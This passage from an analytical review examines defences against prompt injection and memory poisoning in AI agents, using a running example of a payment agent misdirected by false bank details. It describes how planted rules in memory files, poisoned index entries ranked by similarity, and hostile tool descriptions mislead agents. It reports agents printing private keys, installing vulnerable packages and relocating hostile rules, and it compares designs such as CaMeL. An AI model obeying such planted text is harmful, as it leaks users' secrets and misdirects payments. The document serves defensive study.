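A log wouldn't have prevented the false payment, so its absence isn't a root cause under the counterfactual test. A check that blocked changed descriptions until somebody approved them could have prevented the payment, provided the false line arrived in an update and the reviewer noticed it.

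### Why metadata can't simply be removed

Agents need metadata, which is the obvious objection to blaming it. Without descriptions, the payment agent would have to guess which tool converts currencies and what arguments it takes. Identical descriptions wouldn't make the choice neutral either. When Wang gave the models two tools with identical listings, they chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. The practical question is therefore who writes and checks the descriptions.

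The operator can write a fixed description for each tool and discard the supplier's. If the operator also replaces the tool names and schema text, the supplier can no longer pass text to the model through the tool's definition, but still can through the tool's responses. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) takes a milder approach and keeps rules for the agent out of its hardened servers' descriptions. No published attack rate isolates the effect of operator-written descriptions. The argument for them is that they exclude the supplier's text, and the drawback is that someone must update them whenever a tool changes.

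Restricted schemas replace free text with fixed fields, such as a maximum file size. Wang tested these schemas on the tasks where the praised tool's limit was too small. The table shows the share of trials in which each model chose the tool that could complete the task.

| Listing | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% | 89% |
| Structured fields with praise | 75% | 87% |
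| Structured fields only | 88% | 100% |

GPT-5.4-nano had already chosen correctly in 84% of trials with plain prose and no praise, so most of the benefit came from weakening or removing the praise. A supplier can still enter a false limit in a field, and Wang didn't test fields against planted instructions. If the operator controls the schema, it can also limit the damage from poisoning. The adding tool in Invariant Labs' demonstration had a free-text parameter that addition doesn't need, and the agent put the stolen keys there.

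A second model could review or rewrite each description. *ToolTweak* (2025) includes a defence in which a language model paraphrases descriptions as objectively as possible, but a neutral paraphrase may preserve bias that is stated as fact. The closest test of a model as reviewer is in *AgentTrap*, where a model reviewing skills caught most malicious packages and flagged few harmless ones. Skills contain more material to review than short descriptions, so this result may not carry over to descriptions.

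Simple pattern matching is weaker. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, as useful documentation often does.

In Wang's exploratory tests, a system-prompt warning about commercial partners clearly reduced the effect of sales language in only one of five models. A "Sponsored" label made four of the five choose the advertised tool less often, by 26 to 34 points, but someone has to know which descriptions are advertisements to label them.

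The payment agent has only a few tools, so its operator could write their descriptions in an afternoon. An agent choosing from thousands of tools in a public registry would have to rely on the registry to verify the fields and withhold the sales text.

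## The view that stored context carries attacks forward

Agents keep notes, index documents and carry long conversations from step to step so that users don't have to repeat themselves. On this view, the design failure is that an agent saves a stranger's text and later treats it as its own knowledge, so a brief error becomes a lasting one. An operator can vet every tool description and still lose money because of text the agent saved a month earlier.

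*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the payment agent. An email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a user preference and keep forwarding every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

They describe memory with two operations:

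M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

After each session, the system updates its memory using the session's record, which includes tool results. Before a new session, it retrieves stored text that seems relevant to the user's request. Neither step has to preserve the source of the text. In the *MemoryDojo* tests, software placed the retrieved text directly before the user's request. A sentence from an email, which first reached the system as a tool result with no authority, could therefore reappear next to the user's own words.

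The delay also makes such attacks hard to spot when the text arrives. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 34 attacks on memory and document stores, and 31 took effect only when the agent retrieved what it had stored.

### Memory files

A memory file is a text file that an agent reads in later sessions, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or AGENTS.md for Codex. The user, the agent or any program with access to the folder can write to it, and the text doesn't show who wrote which line. The harness loads the file at the start of a session, or the agent opens it when another file refers to it, so no search is needed. The model then treats the contents as standing instructions.

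Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested what happens once a hostile rule is in such a file. They built a sandboxed workspace for a fictional software engineer, with a small programming project, notes on personal finances and files on how the assistant should behave. In each test, they planted one or more of these rules:

- **Private key.** The automatically loaded project file required new code to read the user's private login key and print it.
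- **Vulnerable package.** A file of coding preferences required the agent to install an old software package with known security flaws.
- **Credit card.** The general behaviour file required the agent to recommend a particular card in every answer about finance.

In a probe session, the user gave the agent an ordinary task to which the rule might apply, such as adding a search algorithm to the project. Some experiments ended there. Others continued with an unrelated task, during which the agent might rewrite its files, and then a second probe. Changes to the files carried over from one session to the next. Gadgil and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They repeated each experiment ten times.

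The table shows how often each attack succeeded in a single probe and how often the rule was still in memory after a three-session sequence.

| Model | Key printed | Key rule still stored | Package installed | Package rule still stored | Card recommended | Card rule still stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
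| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model could refuse to follow a rule and still leave it for the next session. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the rule about the key remained after all ten sequences. The model identified the credit card rule as a probable injection and ignored it, but usually asked the user whether to delete it. That caution is defensible because the user might have written the rule, although a weaker model may read the file next. Gadgil and colleagues point out that users close to a usage limit sometimes switch to a weaker model, and Haiku printed the key in 80% of single probes. They didn't test such a switch, so this risk is inferred from separate results.

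Some agents repaired their own memory. Haiku deleted the credit card rule in four of ten sequences, and GPT-5.2 did so in five. Both also wrote themselves a policy on financial advice. The two Codex models usually removed the key rule and replaced it with a ban on code that exposes secrets.

Self-editing could also make an attack worse. In the experiments that used only the package rule, GPT-5.2 never installed the package, so the attack's success rate was 0% even though the model accepted the rule as legitimate. In one example, it moved the rule to AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and left the installation to the user.

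An agent's ordinary work can also carry an attack forward. When Haiku faced the key rule twice, the attack's success rate rose from 60% in the first probe to 100% in the second. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code Haiku had written in the first session, which left a file in the project that printed the key and made another one look normal.

Other sequences used a different attack in each probe. Both rules were still in memory at the end of 93% of these sequences with Opus, 82% with Haiku, 40% with GPT-5.5 and 23% with GPT-5.2. Opus installed the package in 70% of sequences when that attack came before the key attack, but never when it came after. The blatant key rule may have made Opus more likely to treat the package rule as an attack.

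Ten trials leave a wide margin of error. An attack with a true success rate of 25% would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Each rule was also in a different file, so the results don't show which goal is easiest to achieve. Above all, Gadgil and colleagues planted the rules themselves, and they rarely succeeded when they tried to make the agents save hostile rules found in outside content.

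*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports far more success at that stage. The attacker controlled only a document that the user asked an assistant to read, and tried to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of these memories and Kimi-K2.6 saved 95%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions. The two studies used different models, and Pulipaka and colleagues also put more effort into their attacks. They had one model repeatedly revise the hostile text while another criticised its failures, whereas Gadgil and colleagues made only preliminary attempts. Saving a fact about a user is also a more routine step than rewriting a file of standing instructions.

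### A disclosed flaw in Claude Code

An attacker can also write to memory without persuading the model. Gadgil and colleagues describe a 2026 disclosure in which Cisco researchers attacked Claude Code with a malicious package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package changed the agent's global memory files and a hook, which is a command that the harness runs automatically. This hook ran whenever the user submitted a prompt. The changes affected every project and survived new sessions and restarts.

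Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50. A vendor can restrict access to memory that its own software manages. Files such as CLAUDE.md are harder to protect this way because both the user and the agent are supposed to edit them.

### A searchable index

An index holds more text than an agent can load at once. When someone adds a document or a session ends, software splits the material into entries or has a model extract facts from it. It stores each entry with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole passage. When a new request arrives, the software computes an embedding for it and loads the few entries whose embeddings are most similar. The agent uses these entries as background facts or as examples of how to do the task.

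A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

Here q is the request's embedding and k is the entry's. The numerator is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. If both lengths are 1, the fraction equals its numerator.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the payment agent's index has 5,000 entries, and the clerk's request to pay Brandt has the embedding (0.60, 0.80).

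| Entry | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Planted note on where to pay Brandt | (0.47, 0.88) | 0.99 |
| Genuine record of Brandt's bank details | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| Note on last month's payment to Brandt | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Another supplier's delivery address | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |

The planted note scores 0.47 × 0.60 + 0.88 × 0.80, or about 0.99. If the other 4,996 entries are about other matters and score lower, the planted note ranks first, and an agent that loads only one entry would not load the genuine record. A large index doesn't prevent this, because the note only has to outrank the few entries about paying Brandt. The formula doesn't measure whether an entry is true or who wrote it.

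An attacker can raise the note's ranking by wording it like the request they expect. Pulipaka and colleagues automated this step. A model proposed new wordings of a false memory, and their software kept the one most similar on average to a set of likely requests, provided the meaning hadn't changed.

### From direct access to a single document

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) carried out an influential early attack on such indexes in *AgentPoison*. They targeted three agents, one that planned a car's driving, one that answered general-knowledge questions and one that handled health records. The agents' stores held 700 to 23,000 entries, and the researchers added 2 to 20 hostile entries to each. They also searched for a short trigger phrase that would move the embedding of any request containing it close to the hostile entries and away from the genuine ones. In about 82% of tests, every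 entry the agent retrieved was hostile, and in 63% the attack achieved its final effect.

This attacker needed a lot of access. Chen and colleagues could add entries to the store and designed the triggers with full knowledge of the embedding software, although the triggers also worked on other embedding software. The attack also required the user's request to contain the trigger. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls earlier attacks impractical when they require direct access to the memory store or the agent.

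Later research tested attackers with fewer advantages. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) retested an attack in which an ordinary user sends misleading queries to a hospital agent whose memory all staff share, so that the agent will return one patient's records when somebody asks for another's. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question. The agent retrieved at most three entries, and the genuine ones tended to outrank the false ones. The test was small, with one pair of patients, and the agent ranked entries by spelling instead of meaning. *MemPoison* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% for an attacker who can only converse with the agent, but that attack relies on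 a trigger in the later request.

The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* needed neither a trigger nor access to the later conversation. Once an assistant retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. Measured across saving, retrieval and use, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests of conversational behaviour, and in up to 66% of agent tasks related to the false memory.

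Yang and colleagues followed a single poisoned tool result through five memory systems used by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Four of the systems stored some version of the hostile text in over 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, did so in 61%. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, with the lowest rates for Mem0 and Graphiti. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, which left out the instruction.

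The attack succeeded much less often, in at most 5.3% of later tasks, when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the agent worked on several kinds of task. Even then, it succeeded at least once in 45% of runs on the Memora system.

Both this result and the hospital test suggest that experiments with an empty memory overstate the risk to an agent that people have used for months. But the risk depends on how many genuine entries cover the same subject as the planted one. A payment agent with years of notes may have none about a new supplier, so a planted note about that supplier would not compete with any genuine ones.

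### The context of one long task

Within a single task, the agent's growing context also serves as memory. The model rereads all of it at each step rather than retrieving selected parts. Wen and colleagues attribute the high success rates of early injections to this rereading.

Their AGENTSYS system keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context. For the payment agent, it would work as follows:

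1. The main agent requests a tool call, such as opening an invoice, and lists the fields it wants back: an amount, a date and an account number. It has to do this before it sees any of the result.
2. A temporary worker agent receives the raw result, the list of fields and a short record of earlier calls. It doesn't receive the clerk's request or the main agent's conversation.
3. The worker extracts the fields and can call other tools if necessary. If one of these calls could change something, such as by sending a message, a separate model first compares it with the clerk's request. That model never sees the raw result.
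4. If the separate model rejects the call, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the raw result. The worker then tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. The main agent accepts the worker's answer only if it is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. The raw result never enters its context.

Wen and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o-mini. They also removed parts of it to see which ones mattered.

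| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| Full system | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |
| Isolated workers only | 2.19% | 56.10% | 52.61% |
| Checks without isolated workers | 8.62% | 62.49% | 50.19% |

Isolation gave most of the protection, and the checks let the agent complete the tasks that isolation alone had made it fail. On a second benchmark, ASB, the full system's attack success rate was 4.25%. On AgentDojo, the rate rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% on banking tasks when another model repeatedly refined the attacks. The system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

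The barrier is weaker than a list of typed fields suggests, because the main agent's software checks only that the answer is valid JSON. A text field can still carry an instruction. A false account number also gets through, because the main agent requested an account number. The separate model doesn't check the main agent's own calls, including the payment. Wen and colleagues tested only attacks within a task. If the main agent saved the false number as a note, isolation in the next session wouldn't keep it out, because it would already be in the agent's notes.

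### Controls on what an agent remembers

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, and that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. The simplest precaution is therefore to save less. Operators can also label the entries that are saved, approve them, let them expire or restore an earlier version.

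The harness can label each stored entry with its origin and date and show the label to the model at retrieval. A note marked "from an email, not confirmed" gives the payment agent a reason to check the account. The label has to be kept when entries are rewritten, which is difficult. Yang and colleagues found that hostile text spread in all five memory systems, as later sessions copied it into new entries or added it to harmless ones. Software that recorded only the latest author would label these entries as the agent's own work. The harness therefore has to copy each source's label to everything derived from that source, as systems that track information flow do.

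Gadgil and colleagues suggest a related control, in which files with a low trust level can supply facts but can't override safety rules or general behaviour. They didn't test it. The control should work against a planted rule about private keys if ordinary code or a reliable model enforces it. It wouldn't stop a false account number, because low-trust files can still supply facts.

**Approval of writes.** Gadgil and colleagues also recommend explicit review of changes to important memory files, but they did not test this either. Approval could stop a false entry before it spreads, but people find frequent requests annoying. The behaviour file in the *Bad Memory* workspace, written to resemble a real user's, contained an instruction to save useful information and never ask first. Some memory systems also save material in a separate process after the conversation, when the user may no longer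 be there to approve it. A company could require approval only for sensitive subjects such as bank details, and hold those entries until someone has confirmed them with the supplier.

Software can screen entries instead. Sunil and colleagues gave each entry a trust score and found the threshold hard to set. If it was too strict, the system rejected every entry, and if it was too lenient, subtle attacks got through.

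**Expiry.** Their design also reduces an entry's trust score as it ages. Expiry limits how long a false note can do harm, but a note saved in March with a 90-day limit would still misdirect a payment in April. Expiry also deletes correct notes, and an agent that copies an old entry into a new one may reset its age. Competition from newer entries sometimes has a similar effect without an expiry rule. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues found that attack success declined over time in four memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta keeps some of its memory permanently in the context.

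An operator who keeps dated copies of the memory can roll it back to one from before the attack. Someone first has to notice the attack and work out when the false entry arrived. The operator then loses every correct entry saved since that copy was made, unless staff can separate the correct entries from the false ones. Restoring one file may not be enough. In *Bad Memory*, GPT-5.2 moved a hostile rule to a different file, and Haiku wrote the key-printing code into the project itself. The literature offers little guidance on such clean-ups, since few of the safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected deal with recovery.

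### Root cause or amplifier

Critics of this diagnosis can argue that memory only passes on an earlier mistake. By this reasoning, the payment agent's fault in March lay in accepting an emailed claim that bank details had changed, not in saving the false details. This account also fits the finding that agents which save more are easier to exploit, because memory would multiply the effect of the earlier mistake.

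Under the counterfactual test, whether memory is a root cause depends on the payment. If the agent had not saved the unconfirmed details in March, it would have paid the right account in April. Saving them without confirmation is therefore a root cause of the April loss, along with believing the email and failing to check the account against the supplier database. But if the agent had also paid the false account while reading the email in March, a better memory would not have prevented that first payment, and memory would be an amplifier of the attack as a whole.

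*MemoryDojo* shows that the first kind of case is common when attackers tailor their text to the agent's memory. Yang and colleagues had a model refine the hostile text to suit each memory system. With A-MEM, which stores linked notes, the refined text changed the agent's behaviour in the first session in 19% of runs and in at least one later session in 71%. So in at least half of the runs, the attack failed in the first session and succeeded only later, through memory. Without the refinement, the attack was more likely in all five systems to succeed in the first session than in any given later task.

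In the Claude Code case, the malicious package was already running code on the user's machine when it changed the memory files. Those changes could have let the attacker keep control of the agent even after the user uninstalled the package. Protecting the files would have prevented this, but it would not have stopped the package from doing other damage.

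## The view that agents hold too much authority

The malicious package in the Claude Code case could do damage because it ran with the user's permissions. Similarly, text that misleads an agent's model can exploit every permission the agent holds. On the architectural view, some hostile text will always mislead the model, so the design failure is letting the model's output authorise an action. Ordinary code outside the model should decide what the agent may do. The instruction in the email footer might still lead the model to request a transfer, but that code would block it.

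### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from older software. In the textbook example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file, where it records each use. A user without access to that file asks the compiler to save output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The compiler had the company's authority for billing and the user's authority for saving output, and it used the company's authority to save the output. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler open output files with the user's permissions.

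David C argues that nobody can repair a language model this way, and calls it "inherently confusable". The compiler receives the file name as a separate argument, so its code can tie the name to the user who supplied it. A model produces a tool call from its whole context, and nobody can tell from the call whether the clerk or a stranger prompted it. He advises designers to limit the harm a misled model can do, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

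Excess authority can also cause trouble without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI writes that "a runtime credential is not task authority" and advises issuing short-lived credentials for one task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. For example, if a clerk asked the payment agent for a list of open invoices, the agent would receive a credential that let it read invoices but not schedule payments.

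### Lowering privileges when outside text arrives

David C recommends lowering a model's privileges to the level of the person whose text it is processing. The rule comes from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Brandt can't schedule payments from the company's account, so under this rule an agent reading Brandt's email couldn't either.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a related result about leaks by comparing an agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the reference agent. For example, if a calendar assistant already sends its owner's availability to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected instruction to send it reveals nothing new.

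The main theorem concerns a monitor, a program that allows or blocks each tool call. If, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, the agent is secure in this sense, whatever its plan. Dongol checked the proof by computer. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on secret data. The theorem covers leaks but not harmful actions, so it doesn't directly apply to a false payment.

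The monitor must revoke the agent's tools before any untrusted text enters the context. If the agent reads an email and then an account number while it still has its sending tool, it can send the number before the tool is revoked. Revoking the tool between the two reads is also too late, because the agent may already have secrets in memory when it reads the email.

The drawback of the rule is that an agent can't reply to an email if reading it removes the agent's sending tool. Restoring the tool in the same conversation isn't safe, because the email is still in the context, so Dongol restores it only in a fresh session. The payment agent has to read an invoice before paying it, so under a literal version of the rule it could never pay. A practical design has to let it pay without letting the invoice's text control the payment.

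### Workflow identity hijacking

In September 2026, the security company Noma Security described an attack that works without misleading the model. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives an example in which an outsider writes to an organisation's public support address and asks for information from the finance director's latest email. The AI workflow that answers the support inbox has access that the outsider doesn't, and it uses that access to find the email and send the information back.

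Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma Labs, distinguishes prompt injection, which changes the instructions a model follows, from cases where the model carries out a valid request with the wrong person's authority.

Better filtering wouldn't necessarily stop this manipulation, because the message is an ordinary question with no hidden command. A filter strict enough to block it would probably also block the same question from a colleague. Better role enforcement might not help either. The operator set up the workflow to answer the inbox, so a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would still answer. It could refuse only if the operator had also written a rule about who may receive what and the model could identify the sender, in which case the model would be doing the job of an access control system.

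Levi recommends that workflows check the sender's domain and drop requests from outside the organisation. This would stop the outsider, provided the mail system detects forged addresses, but a junior employee could still ask for the finance director's email. He also recommends an explicit authorisation check between the model's output and any sensitive action. If that check used the requester's own access rights, which is also the repair for the compiler, it would stop both the outsider and the junior employee.

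According to Noma, the weakness affected Google Workflows, and Google has confirmed a fix. IT Brew mentions no victims, so the report is evidence of a design flaw but not of how often attackers exploit it. In August 2026, Google began releasing a test version of identity attribution for automated flows in Workspace Studio (Google, 2026). According to Google, administrators can also require a user's approval for sensitive steps, pause flows, or withdraw one flow's access to a service such as Drive. Withdrawing access limits the damage but also denies the service to every legitimate request to that flow.

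### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt to let an agent use untrusted data without taking orders from it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't read any email or other untrusted data at this point.
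2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the privileged model doesn't see.
3. If the plan needs a fact from a piece of text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return data, such as an amount or a name.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
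5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a Python function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

For the payment agent, the plan might look like this:

```
email  = read_email("Brandt invoice")
bill   = quarantined_model("Find amount and account", email)
rate   = get_rate("EUR")
amount = bill.amount * rate
record = lookup_supplier("Brandt")
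send_money(record.account, amount)
```

As with Girrens and Wang's agent, an instruction in the email can't add a step to the finished plan. It can only change what the quarantined model returns.

Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension of CaMeL that simplifies the source labels to four ranks. From most to least trusted, these are trusted, user, untrusted and quarantined. A value that depends on several others takes the least trusted rank among them. If the operator marks the supplier database as trusted, the labels spread as follows:

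| Value | What it depends on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Brandt" | The clerk's request | User |
| `email` | The supplier's message | Untrusted |
| `bill.amount` and `bill.account` | The quarantined model's reading of the email | Quarantined |
| `rate` | The currency vendor's tool | Untrusted |
| `amount` | `bill.amount` and `rate` | Quarantined |
| `record.account` | The supplier database and "Brandt" | User |

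One of their example policies forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted, meaning it came from a source ranked below the user. If the plan had used `bill.account`, the policy would have blocked the payment, whatever the account number. But it also blocks the plan above, because the amount comes from the invoice, so under this policy the agent could never pay an invoice.

The operator therefore needs a looser policy. It could require an untainted recipient but accept an amount from the invoice if it matches a purchase order or the clerk approves it. An account number in the email would then never reach the payment tool. The label on the database also has to be right. If the agent had copied false bank details from an email into the database in March without keeping their untrusted label, the April lookup would return them as trusted.

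A policy can use the list of permitted readers to prevent leaks. For example, if only the company and Brandt may read the invoice, the policy can stop the agent from emailing its contents to anyone else.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes a remaining weakness called branch steering. If the plan contains the condition "pay today if the invoice is overdue, otherwise wait", an attacker can trigger the payment by supplying a false due date. The attacker can choose among the branches the privileged model wrote but can't add a new one.

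### Simpler patterns and an information-flow planner

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out six design patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. CaMeL is the paper's example of the code-then-execute pattern.

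| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Little through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge the attacker's own document |
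| Dual LLM | One model plans with placeholders, and another without tools reads the text behind them | Change the text behind a placeholder |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

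The action selector is the safest of these against hostile tool results, but it couldn't run the payment agent, which has to use what it reads. The map-reduce pattern would suit a clerk finding this month's invoices among thousands of files. A hostile file could be miscounted as an invoice but couldn't make the agent send the other files to anyone. Most of the patterns only partly restrict data flow, so an operator who adopts plan-then-execute still needs a check on the account number.

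Information-flow control, an older technique that CaMeL borrows, labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), applies this technique to an agent that plans as it works. It labels data as tools read it. If a new value is less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable instead of showing it to the planning model, so the context's trust level doesn't drop. FIDES relies on its policies to prevent leaks and doesn't hide values merely because they are confidential.

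Later papers disagree about what enforces those policies. *MemLineage* (2026) describes FIDES as a deterministic planner that refuses tool calls whose labels break a policy. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) claims that the language model does all the enforcement, which would leave it open to persuasion. The first description has more support, since *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) also attributes control to policies on tool calls. That paper objects instead that FIDES can record a path from a source to an action but can't tell whether the source influenced the model's reasoning.

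Labels also tend to spread. A model's answer may depend on anything in its context, so a cautious system has to give the answer the labels of everything the model read. After a few steps, every value may carry every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". CaMeL delays the problem by giving the quarantined model only the text it needs for one question, but a single summary of forty emails will still carry the labels of all forty senders.

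### What these designs cost

Two recent tests ran CaMeL on newer models than those available when it was introduced. The first, in *ToolFence* (2026), compares CaMeL with a rival system also called ToolFence. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, ToolFence has an isolated model turn the user's request into a list of permitted calls. For a payment, the list fixes the recipient, the amount and how many times the agent may pay. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list.

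With the model Qwen3-max, the results were as follows:

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 61.1% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 65.4% |

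CaMeL was also slow, averaging 81.7 seconds on 200 AgentDojo tasks, compared with 10.3 seconds for ToolFence and 6.3 seconds for the undefended agent. The paper attributes this to CaMeL's repeated model calls to write code. ToolFence's creators had a reason to want their own system to perform better, so the gap between the two may be smaller in independent tests.

The attacks that got past CaMeL are more informative than the ranking. MCPTox plants its attacks in tool descriptions, which CaMeL's planner must read to write a plan and treats as trusted. That probably explains why 12.3% of them succeeded. AgentLAB spreads an attack over many records that the agent encounters during a long task. According to *ToolFence*, attackers can insert false options that look like legitimate next steps, and a system that checks only whether each step is permitted has trouble excluding them.

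In the second test, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL in every agent of systems where one agent delegates work to others. They used five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. More capable models seem to be better at writing a whole program in advance, but they still need to know what each tool will return. The benchmarks' standard tool descriptions omit this, so the researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output.

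Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo without CaMeL, and in 0.2% with it. All the remaining successes had the same cause. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator received the applicants' full details from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and pasted the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so it followed a hostile instruction from the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though no single agent had broken CaMeL's rules.

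The fix gave each agent two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. No attack then succeeded in 949 tests per model, but the extra channel lowered scores on the benchmark of professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. Every configuration ran without security policies, so the tests show that hostile text couldn't add steps, but they provide little evidence on whether it could put a false account number in a planned payment.

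### The claim that training can't guarantee separation

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (February 2026), Bhattarai and Vu argue that no amount of training can guarantee that a model keeps commands separate from data. Their theorem covers any system that puts trusted instructions and untrusted text into one stream of tokens and relies on the model to tell them apart. In every such system, they claim, some text has a nonzero probability of making the model treat an attacker's words as a trusted instruction.

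Their reasoning starts from the fact that the token stream contains no unforgeable mark of where text came from. A processor checks a separate table of permissions before executing the contents of its memory, but a model has to infer from the tokens alone which text to treat as instructions. An attacker can therefore imitate a role marker or search for phrasing that the model misclassifies.

The published proof is a sketch, and part of its reasoning is hasty. Reserved tokens, like those used in structured queries, can give a harness a mark that attackers can't type, but nothing in the model forces its next step to respect that mark. So training still gives no guarantee, though the reason differs slightly from the one in the proof.

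The theorem is also weaker than its wording suggests, because a probability above zero can be extremely small. Normally, a model that samples its output gives almost every possible text at least a tiny chance, so the theorem would hold for a model that obeyed a stranger once in a trillion attempts. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that training can't rule failure out, not that every deployment will fail or that training is useless.

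A missing guarantee is therefore different from a high failure rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who sends twenty emails has a 64% chance of at least one success against a model that falls for 5% of them, and a 0.002% chance against a model that falls for one in a million. Neither model is guaranteed to resist, but a company might reasonably trust the second with small payments. Real attackers can learn from their failures, so these figures may understate their chances.

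A low failure rate in tests doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist every attack either. In experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.4% on attacks of that kind. Better-written attacks may succeed more often.

Bhattarai and Vu propose a design in which the model can only suggest actions from a fixed list, and ordinary code decides whether to carry them out. They aim to lose less than 10% of the agent's task success but report no tests. In the *ToolFence* comparison on AgentDojo, CaMeL lost about 35% of the undefended agent's successes and ToolFence about 3%, so the target looks attainable, at least on that benchmark.

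### Authenticated Workflows and its assumptions

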